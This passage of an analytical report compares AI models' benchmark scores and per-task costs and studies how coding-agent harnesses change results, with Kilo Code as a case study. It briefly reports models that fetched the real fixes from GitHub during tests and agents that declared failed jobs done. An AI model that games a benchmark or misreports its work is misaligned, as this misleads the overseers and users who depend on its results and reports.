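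Some of those results closely match OpenAI's own. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where OpenAI had reported 57.9%. On 657 private AutomationBench tasks, Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule 41.6% of the time, compared with OpenAI's figure of 41.4%. With partial credit, Astra scored 69% and Sol 60%. That nine-point gain is much smaller than the 23 points OpenAI reported with all-or-nothing scoring, which is consistent with much of the larger gain coming from the scoring method.

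DeepSWE is the exception, with no improvement from Sol to Astra in Artificial Analysis's runs. OpenAI had reported Astra slightly ahead, but here Astra scored 68% and Sol 72%. That difference is about 14 of 339 attempts (113 tasks, three attempts each) and could be chance. Astra's seven-point lead over Sol on the September Coding Agent Index came from the other two benchmarks.

Astra also did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks from 44 occupations. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Perhaps Astra stops too early on this kind of work, although taking fewer turns helps keep its cost down.

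### What a task cost

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of a task from the tokens a model used and the price of each type of token, including cached input. It averages the cost within each test, then weights the tests as it does for the score. On the launch version of the index, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.58 per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.40, at identical token prices. The new model wrote about 30% more output, an average of 48,000 tokens per task, and took more turns on the agent tests. Extra turns also add input charges, so the total cost can rise faster than the output.

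The cost of the whole benchmark run rose by even more, 57%, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026). Both increases can be right, because a test with hundreds of questions can account for most of the total cost but only a small part of the weighted average.

These costs help show how much of the improvement came simply from doing more work, which Google's launch results left unclear. Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash at medium effort cost $0.41 per task and scored 57, while the older model at high effort cost $0.40 and scored 56. The new model was therefore one point better for about the same money, and the other two points of its gain cost an extra 17 cents per task. The scores are rounded, so this is approximate, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from extra tokens that Google's customers paid for.

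In the September index, Astra cost $3.26 per task at its highest effort level. Gemini cost $1.24 at high effort and $0.93 at medium, according to figures the website Tabbit (2026) recorded from Artificial Analysis's pages on 20 September. Astra at its highest effort was thus about 2.6 times as expensive per task as Gemini at high effort. Since Astra's token prices were 13 times as high, Gemini used about five times as many tokens, after allowing for the different prices of input, output and cached text. Gemini's cost per task had roughly doubled since its launch because the index now contained longer, harder jobs.

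The comparison also depends on effort level. Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort, less than Gemini at medium. Artificial Analysis also plots a cost frontier, the set of models for which no rival scores at least as well for less money. Gemini 3.8 Flash was on it at launch, but two days later, after Astra's release and a change to the index, no Google model was. When Artificial Analysis updated the index again, all five of Astra's effort levels were on the frontier. Given the costs above, Astra at one of its lower settings almost certainly matched or beat Gemini's score for less money on this mix of tasks, despite its far higher token price.

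Gemini's prices will double on 1 January 2027. If its token use stays the same, the $1.24 task will then cost $2.48, about three-quarters of the cost of Astra at maximum effort. Gemini is faster, however. It produced about 300 output tokens per second at launch, while Artificial Analysis later measured 39 for Astra, so Gemini's extra tokens won't necessarily make users wait longer.

OpenAI says Astra costs less per task than earlier models. This holds when comparing settings that score equally well, because a customer can run Astra at lower effort and still match Sol. At maximum effort, however, Astra cost about 60% more than Sol on the Intelligence Index and 15% more on the Coding Agent Index, where it averaged $7.09 per task. Astra's token price was two and a half times Sol's, and using fewer tokens offset much of that difference but not all of it.

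All these figures use API prices. Artificial Analysis notes that many people use coding agents through a subscription instead. For them, heavy token use is less likely to increase their bill than to make them reach a usage limit sooner.

### From cost per attempt to cost per success

At autumn 2026 list prices without caching, a job that takes 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost about $1.88 on Gemini and $25 on Astra. Input accounts for $1.50 of the Gemini total and $20 of the Astra total. These figures assume the tokens are spread over many requests, so that OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts does not apply. That much input relative to output is not unusual. On a later version of the Intelligence Index, Astra used about 31 input tokens for each output token.

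That comparison assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and that both succeed. If Gemini needs five times as many tokens, as it did on average on the index, its attempt costs $9.38. To allow for failure, divide by the success rate:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts per success on average, so each success costs four times as much as an attempt. This calculation assumes that someone detects every failure and that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before.

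The table applies it using two pairs of success rates from OpenAI's launch table. On DeepSWE, Gemini scored 73.8% and Astra 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. The token counts are invented, so the table doesn't show the actual cost of running either benchmark.

| Assumption about Gemini | Cost per attempt, Gemini / Astra | Cost per success at DeepSWE rates, Gemini / Astra | Cost per success at Terminal-Bench 4.0 rates, Gemini / Astra |
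|---|---|---|---|
| Same tokens as Astra, 2026 prices | $1.88 / $25 | $2.54 / $33.74 | $9.82 / $43.18 |
| Five times the tokens, 2026 prices | $9.38 / $25 | $12.70 / $33.74 | $49.08 / $43.18 |
| Five times the tokens, 2027 prices | $18.75 / $25 | $25.41 / $33.74 | $98.17 / $43.18 |

On work where the two models succeed equally often, Gemini is cheaper in every case. On work like Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Gemini succeeds a third as often, it is cheaper per success only if each attempt costs less than a third as much as one by Astra. If Gemini uses five times as many tokens as Astra, its attempts cost more than that even at the introductory price.

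If a developer also spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs about $62 on Gemini and $60 on Astra, assuming the Terminal-Bench success rates and that Gemini uses no more tokens than Astra. Gemini's tokens cost one-thirteenth as much, but the buyer pays for more than five reviews per success with Gemini and fewer than two with Astra. An automatic test suite restores most of Gemini's advantage. The agent's own report is not a reliable check, because the agents that Zapier analysed had usually declared the job done when they failed.

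The assumption that attempts are independent is the weaker one. A model often fails a job for a reason that would make it fail again, such as not knowing what a valid chip design needs. If Gemini failed the same four-fifths of the jobs on every try, a buyer who tried each job once would still pay the cost per success in the table, but retrying the failed jobs would add to the bill without completing any of them. Running a sample of one's own jobs two or three times each would show whether failures usually repeat.

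### How long the ranking lasted

Astra was OpenAI's best value for less than four weeks. On 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). On the Coding Agent Index, it scored one point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost. It achieved that score at its second-highest effort level and scored three points lower at the highest, so paying for more reasoning can make results worse.

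Google ranked seventh among companies on the Intelligence Index on 4 September. By 30 September, with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted it among the top three.

In November OpenAI replaced its models again. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher, with token prices 20% lower. Gemini 4 Neon followed a day later, scoring slightly higher than Google's previous best model and costing about 17% less per task. Willison (2026) noted that introductory rates on two other Gemini 4 models were due to double on 1 December.

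Staying with one model can be expensive. A company that ran 1,000 jobs a month like those in the September index would have paid $3,260 a month for Astra and $720 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If adjusting its prompts and repeating its tests cost $5,000, switching to Sol would recover that cost in about two months. At 100 jobs a month it would take about twenty months, and the saving might never justify the work.

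Customers did not have to change supplier to get that saving, because OpenAI makes both GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra, which Artificial Analysis compared on the same index. A customer tied to OpenAI could still move to the cheaper model, but one whose contract or software specified Astra could not. This supports the part of Ball's argument that says buyers should be able to replace a model quickly. It gives less support to the idea that they need a harness that works with every company's models.

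The newest model is not always the right replacement. OpenAI promised better coding in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra level with the original Astra on the Coding Agent Index, and GPT-6.2 Sol three points below GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol's score fell mainly because it did 14 points worse on questions about existing code, where it more often left out key facts. A team that uses its agent mostly to explain an unfamiliar codebase would have done better to keep GPT-6.1 Sol.

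## Experiments that change the harness or combine models

A developer who switches models usually keeps the same harness, but the new model's published scores often come from a different one. Models are technically separate from harnesses only if those scores carry over to the developer's harness. In 2026, a number of researchers tested this by running several models in several harnesses. On ordinary coding tasks, the harness often affected the cost more than the share of tasks solved. But some pairings of model and harness did surprisingly badly, and on one well-known test, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to nearly 100%.

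### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

One can split the score of model m in harness h into four parts:

S(m,h) = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The average covers every combination of model and harness in the test. The model effect is the model's mean across harnesses minus that average, and the harness effect is the harness's mean across models minus the same average. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does in a particular harness than the average and these two effects predict.

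**Illustration 1.** Model A scores 70 in harness X and 60 in harness Y, while model B scores 65 and 55. The overall average is 62.5. A averages 65, so its model effect is +2.5, and X averages 67.5, so its harness effect is +5. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 70, A's score in X, so the interaction is zero, as it is for the other three combinations. A scores five points higher than B in both harnesses, so a team that works in Y can choose its model from a test in X.

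**Illustration 2.** A's scores stay the same, but B now scores 65 in X and 62 in Y. The average is 64.25, A's model effect is +0.75 and X's harness effect is +3.25. Their sum gives a predicted score of 68.25 for A in X. A scores 70, so the interaction is +1.75. A leads B by five points in X but trails by two in Y. A team that works in Y would pick the wrong model if it relied on a test in X, so it has to retest both models in its own harness.

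A model and harness can be technically separable even when the harness has a large effect on scores. In the first illustration, both models score ten points lower in Y, which is a good reason to avoid Y but doesn't affect the choice between A and B. The interaction between model and harness makes a switch unpredictable, and it can matter even when the ranking stays the same. If B scored 59 in Y, A would lead by one point instead of five, and a buyer might not want to pay extra for A.

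Scores also vary between runs of the same model and harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies this kind of split to medical tasks, therefore adds a part for this variation. Without repeated runs, researchers can easily mistake it for an interaction.

### The same models in several harnesses

Leaderboards suggest that the harness has a large effect on a model's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares entries for the same model on the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and finds that their scores differ by much more than the standard errors of most entries. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites practitioners' reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects, changed by 4 to 10 points when the harness changed. But the teams behind leaderboard entries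 choose which models to submit and may tune their harness to the test, so these comparisons are not controlled.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a controlled experiment with three harnesses as their makers ship them: Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. They ran seven models in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on 445 other tasks. They also repeated runs with nothing changed. They blocked internet access because, in early trials with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub 71% of the time.

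On the hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes, switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across the four models.

Earlier studies found much wider gaps, including a 27.4-point spread between five harnesses running the same model. Liu and Han note that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Part of the spread therefore came from how well the researchers connected each harness to the benchmark.

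Liu and Han did find some interactions. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, solved 78.2% of the larger set in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, but only 70.1% in OpenCode. One likely cause is the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode attempts ended this way, and 33 failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks instead of 86. The gain was about six or seven tasks per run, or 1.5 points on the whole set, so the limit probably doesn't explain all of the deficit.

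This interaction would affect someone upgrading from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 69.7% in Claude Code and 66.6% in OpenCode. They would gain 8.5 points in Claude Code but only 3.5 in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode did best on the hard tasks, solving 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart with the same model, so an interaction can also depend on the tasks.

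*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. One harness was Pi, which, like OpenCode, gives the model separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

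GLM-5.3 scored one point higher in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent. The same gain would have put Inkling at about 91% in Pi, but it scored 84%. Across all attempts, differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.65%, the interaction between model and harness 0.36%, and the harness 0.29%. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts. Two of the three models scored close to 100%, which left little room for any harness to make a difference.

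The two September models ran the same benchmark in different harnesses. Astra solved 96.9% of the tasks in Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Of the 51 hardest tasks, Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30. Changing the harness changed the number of those 51 tasks solved by 11 for Inkling, four for Kimi K3 and one for GLM-5.3. The harness could therefore account for some of the 16-task gap between Astra and Gemini, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

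Across a wider range of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. That ratio depends on which models are compared, since adding a weak one widens the model gap. The analysis also has no interaction term, so it cannot show whether a model's lead carries over from one harness to another.

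A stronger model may be less sensitive to its harness, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with higher scores varied less between harnesses (correlation −0.73), but on another, score and variation had little relationship (+0.16). In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every harness.

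### The harness and the bill

Costs varied more than scores. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Part of the reason is the text that a harness sends with every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens of the three. It took 141 steps, compared with Claude Code's 104, and re-sent a growing history each time. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness's effect on token use depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in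 every harness.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed by no more than eight points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The real gap is probably smaller, because Goose may count its tokens differently. Its total works out to only 500 to 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's figure is implausibly low for an agent that sends its history back to the model at each step. The paper also lists differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

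Even a twofold difference in token use between harnesses would change the cost comparison between the two September models. Artificial Analysis found that Astra at maximum effort cost about 2.6 times as much per task as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pi halved token use for Kimi K3 but not for GLM-5.3. If another harness halved Astra's token use and left Gemini's unchanged, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. A team comparing the two models needs to measure both cost and quality in its own harness.

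### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then complete a series of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, describes the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

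The foundation originally excluded special harnesses from its official scores and gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. In its early tests, one harness that researchers built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A high score might therefore have reflected the researchers' knowledge of certain games.

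In July, OpenAI found that this setup discarded information its models normally keep. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the models reason privately before each action, and that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

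OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these two settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined result, so the contribution of each setting is unknown.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, agreed that general settings are fair if every API customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still objected to harnesses built for the benchmark.

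When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on games the organization keeps off the public internet. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort level | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
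|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every effort level. With the adapter, scores barely varied by effort level. In the Standard harness, Astra had to reconstruct much of its understanding at each move, which may be why extra reasoning helped so much there. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores probably mean little.

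Reports of Astra's score differ mainly because they use different rows and columns of this table. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the Standard result. OpenAI published 99.9%, the best adapter result at any effort level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft of the launch post had 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at maximum effort. It also reports that Chollet once gave the Standard score as 66%.

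Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as OpenAI's results table does. Sol's figure came from the official harness without the two settings, so the matching score for Astra is 62.7%. The gain is still 55 points, far too large to attribute to the harness.

The comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash is less certain because ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't state which harness Gemini used. It lists Gemini at 35% and Astra at 99.95%, a gap of about 65 points. If Gemini ran in the Standard harness, the gap between the two models in that harness is about 28 points.

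Any harness that connects to OpenAI's Responses interface can turn on the two settings, so this gain does not depend on Codex. But a harness that uses only the features all models share would lose the gain, so harnesses need some code for each provider. Even with that code, a user who switches from Astra to Gemini halfway through a job presumably can't take the preserved reasoning along, because only OpenAI can read it.

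A company can also produce a large gain with someone else's model. NVIDIA reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. The result is for the complete system, so it doesn't show which parts were necessary.

### Several models on one task

GitHub's Project HydraFusion combines models from several companies inside Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The user selects HydraFusion like a single model, and the orchestration software chooses how to do the job. *Project HydraFusion* describes three patterns, which the hotel's faulty night count can illustrate.

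In the "single" pattern, one model makes the whole repair. In a "cascade", a cheaper model drafts the repair, and a quality gate either accepts it or passes the job to a stronger model. In a "critique", one model drafts the repair, a model from a different family reviews it, and the first model revises it once. The reviewer has no tools and cannot edit files, but it might notice, for example, that the draft wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year.

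HydraFusion estimates how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs, and chooses the simplest pattern it predicts will succeed. A rule called a policy turns those estimates into a choice of pattern and models. GitHub tested fixed policies on Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE and CheckpointBench, an internal benchmark based on real Copilot sessions. It ran every model at medium effort with the same tools and limits, and counted the cost of every draft, review, retry and escalation. The table compares the best configuration with Claude Opus 5 working alone.

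| Benchmark | Quality against Opus 5 | Estimated cost against Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.9 points | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | −1.5 points | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | −0.1 points | 65% lower |

A cascade can beat its strongest member because the two models fail on different tasks. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.20 per job and solves 80% of them, while a strong one costs $1 and solves 85%. If the gate catches every failure and passes it to the strong model, which solves half of them, the pair solves 90% of jobs at an average cost of $0.40. If the gate misses half of the failures, the pair solves 85% for $0.30. The benefit depends heavily on the gate, and some coding jobs have no good automatic check.

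The quality figures are probably optimistic, because GitHub refined HydraFusion repeatedly on the same three benchmarks and reported the best result. The 4.9-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is only about four of its 89 tasks, and could come from picking the luckiest of many configurations. Luck is less likely to explain cost reductions of 36% to 67%. But GitHub's table compares HydraFusion only with Opus 5, leaving out both GPT-5.6 Sol, its other baseline, and any cheaper model working alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from combining models and how much from using Opus 5 less often.

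HydraFusion shows that one product can use models from competing companies without making the user manage them. GitHub achieved this by testing combinations and tuning the policy, and it plans to evaluate new models before adding them. That takes more work than flipping the toggle Ball described, although GitHub does it once for all its customers.

### Developing the model and harness together

OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 experiment also supports the case for building the model and harness together. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long, and ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A harness that works differently puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the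 base models varied far less.

On ordinary repository work, however, a company's own harness gave its models little advantage. On the larger task set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in either of the other two harnesses, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the hard tasks, it scored no higher in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in the other three.

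One possible reason for the difference from ARC-AGI-3 is that a code project preserves much of the agent's progress. If the agent forgets why it changed a function, it can reread the file and rerun the tests. In a puzzle game, the rules the agent has worked out exist only in its reasoning and notes. If this is right, the choice of harness should matter most on long jobs where the files do not record what the agent has learned, such as which approaches to a bug have already failed.

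Codex's new note-keeping is meant for such jobs. Besides the notes and the searchable earlier windows, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a token budget that limits the active context and a tool, new_context, that the model can call to start a fresh window. According to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026), Codex gives the model the amount of room left at each call, so the model can start a new window before it runs out. At launch users had to switch the feature on, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

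Another harness could copy most of this by counting tokens, saving the conversation, and giving the model tools to search it and start a new window. OpenAI has not documented the format of its notes, but a competitor could design its own. Any training that taught Astra when to write a note and what to put in it would be harder to copy.

Astra seems to keep some of that skill outside Codex. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, where notes were the model's only memory of its reasoning, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. It scored 62.7%, far above Sol's 7.8%, although better notes were surely not the only reason. The gap between 62.7% and 98.6% at the same effort level suggests that notes alone are a poor substitute for the preserved reasoning. OpenAI's launch post does not include Codex scores with and without the new feature, so the feature's value for coding is unknown.

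The speed-up in computer use is harder to divide between model and harness, because OpenAI's 1.9-fold figure on Mind2Web combines Astra with the updated Codex. In the OSWorld 2.0 simulations, Astra was also nearly 1.9 times as fast as Sol. The benchmarks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but the similarity suggests that much of the speed-up may come from the model, in which case Astra would bring it to other harnesses too. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by running Sol and Astra in both the old and the new Codex, but it published the time saved between only two of those four combinations.

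A company's own harness is not always the fastest. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares two ways of running GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, on computer tasks. At medium effort, an agent that called OpenAI's API directly completed 75.6% of tasks and took 119 seconds per task, while Codex completed 67.6% and took 189 seconds. At high effort, their success rates were within two percentage points, but Codex took about twice as long. This is only indirect evidence about Astra, which is a different model, but an independent toolmaker might well match or improve on Codex's speed.

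The ARC Prize Foundation expects the most general harness ideas to end up inside the models or their APIs. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique applied by outside software and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If note-keeping goes the same way, toolmakers will be able to use it without copying Codex, but they will depend on each model company's version of it.

### Combinations that remain untested

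None of these experiments runs both Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same two harnesses, which is the minimum needed to calculate an interaction between model and harness. DeepSWE runs both models in one harness, where they tie. A useful next test would run both models in Codex, Antigravity and mini-SWE-agent, several times each, on long jobs such as those in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini's low score there could then be compared with Astra's in the same harness, so a difference in harness couldn't explain any gap.

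The experiments also measure only part of technical separation. Liu and Han left most settings at the harness makers' defaults, so their results show how a switch affects the score without tuning, but not how long an engineer would need to recover a loss. OpenCode's eight-point deficit with Qwen3.8-27B might take an afternoon to fix or require a redesign. The coding studies also keep one model for the whole task, so they don't show how well a model can take over a half-finished job from another company's model.

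## Kilo Code's JetBrains plugin as a case

Kilo Code is an open-source coding agent that can use models from competing companies. Its maker, Kilo, is a startup with $8 million in seed funding, according to VentureBeat. The agent runs in a terminal, in Microsoft's VS Code, and in JetBrains editors such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm. In September 2026, commentators cited the JetBrains plugin as a sign that models were separating from the software that runs them.

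The plugin adds a Kilo panel to the editor, where the developer chooses a model and a mode (a preset of instructions, tools and restrictions). Ask mode answers questions about the code without changing it, Plan mode researches a change before anyone edits, Code mode makes the change, and Debug mode looks for the cause of a failure. An Agent Manager runs several agents at once. Each agent has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project that shares its Git history, so the agents don't overwrite each other's files.

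### One request, from the editor and back

Suppose the developer with the faulty night count works in IntelliJ IDEA, selects Code mode and pastes the hotel guest's complaint into the Kilo panel. Kilo's *JetBrains Plugin Architecture* describes a plugin with a frontend, which draws the panel, and a backend, which handles the project. Both normally run on the developer's computer, but the backend can run on a remote server if the project is there.

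The agent runs in Kilo's command-line program, which is separate from both halves. The plugin includes a copy of this program, and the backend unpacks it and starts it as a private local server with a random password. The program is the harness. According to Kilo's *CLI Runtime Architecture*, it runs the agent loop and tools, checks permissions, stores sessions and routes each model request. Kilo's VS Code extension starts the same program.

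The harness can send the model request to Kilo Gateway, Kilo's hosted service, which forwards it to a model company. It can also contact a provider such as OpenAI directly, using the developer's own API key. A third option is to use a model on the developer's own machine, through a program such as Ollama or LM Studio, so the code does not have to leave that machine. Kilo's *Cloud Platform Architecture* places model providers outside Kilo's trust boundary, so Kilo doesn't vouch for what happens to code after it reaches them.

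By default, the JetBrains plugin requires the user's permission for edits and shell commands, so when the model requests an edit to the table of month lengths, a question appears in the panel. After the developer approves, the harness changes the file. It also keeps Git-based snapshots, so the developer can see which lines changed and undo the changes. If the agent worked in a separate worktree, the developer can run and debug that copy before merging it.

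This design separates the editor from the harness and the harness from the model. Only the separation between harness and model is relevant to the commentators' claim, and the routing code in the command-line program provides it, so it isn't specific to JetBrains. The plugin mainly shows that one harness can serve several editors.

### What a change of model leaves alone

If the developer switches from Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the modes, tools, permission rules, project settings and search index stay the same, because they belong to the harness. A rule that requires approval for shell commands applies to both models.

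Cached history, however, does not carry over between companies' models. At the rates on Kilo's *OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra*, reading a 200,000-token session history from Astra's cache costs $0.20 per request. If the developer moves that session to Astra from another company's model, OpenAI has no stored copy, so the first request costs $2.50 just to write the history to the cache. Frequent switching can therefore cancel out the saving from using a cheaper model for the easy steps.

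The history may not even fit in the new model's context window. In July 2026, Kilo's *New Models from Meta, Kat Coder and Moonshot AI* introduced some models with context windows of a million tokens and one, KAT-Coder-Pro V2.5, with 256,000. Moving a 400,000-token session to KAT-Coder would mean dropping or compressing more than a third of its history.

Models also use the same tools differently. Kilo found that MiniMax M2.7 read a lot before writing anything, using an average of 2.8 million input tokens per trial. This helped it find bugs that other models missed, but raised the cost and the risk of running out of time. Claude models tended to issue shorter, more targeted commands, so a time limit that suits Claude might stop MiniMax before it finishes.

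Kilo's permission settings also cannot make a model accept a job that it refuses. Refusals affect ordinary testing too. Terminal-Bench attributes most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 to refusals and to answers that exceeded the output limit.

The harness needs special code to handle some of these differences. Kilo warns in its catalogue that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning details must be kept when the model calls tools over several turns. Kilo built its command-line program on OpenCode, the harness in which Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower than in two others. Kilo has since changed the code, so its users may not have the same problem, but the fact that Kilo offers a model does not prove that it works well there.

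Model companies can reduce the problem through training. KwaiPilot, which makes KAT-Coder, varied the tool formats, workspace layouts and context formats so that the model would adapt to different harnesses. That should make a model easier to move between them, though not necessarily stronger. KAT-Coder-Pro V2.5 completed 50.3% of the tasks in Kilo's own benchmark, well below the leading models.

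### What Kilo's benchmark measures

That benchmark, KiloBench, runs many models in Kilo's harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Kilo reports the share of tasks each model completes and the cost of its tokens, including those used for reasoning and repeated context. Kilo also feeds the results into a router that picks models for users who don't want to choose one themselves.

On Kilo's leaderboard, "cost per attempt" means the cost of a complete run through the benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.8, Kilo gives $85.19 per attempt and $0.97 per task. The table uses scores and costs from Kilo's model rankings, and its last column divides the cost of a run by the number of tasks the model solved.

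| Model | Tasks completed | Cost of a full run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3% | $107.29 | $1.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | $87.41 | $1.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.2% | $91.41 | $1.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.3% | $112.27 | $1.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.3% | $2.58 | $0.04 |

Astra's four-point lead over Gemini is small enough to be due to chance. If Kilo ran each model five times, as it did with Opus 4.8, Astra succeeded in about 18 more of 445 attempts than Gemini did.

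Gemini cost 5% more than Astra in Kilo, which is surprising because Artificial Analysis had found Astra at its highest effort to be about 2.6 times as expensive per task as Gemini.

One possible reason is that Gemini does extra work on each task, but that presumably raised Artificial Analysis's costs too. Caching may also have worked less well for Gemini in Kilo's harness. It cut Gemini's bill by a factor of more than three in the hotel example, so losing it would be enough to explain the reversal. Different tasks or effort levels could also have contributed. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash cost $104.49 and $80.31 per run in Kilo, which suggests that the cause is not specific to 3.8 Flash.

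Whatever the cause, a developer who chose Gemini for Kilo because of Artificial Analysis's cost figures might not save any money. On this evidence, the two models are fairly close in quality inside Kilo, but their relative cost differs between harnesses.

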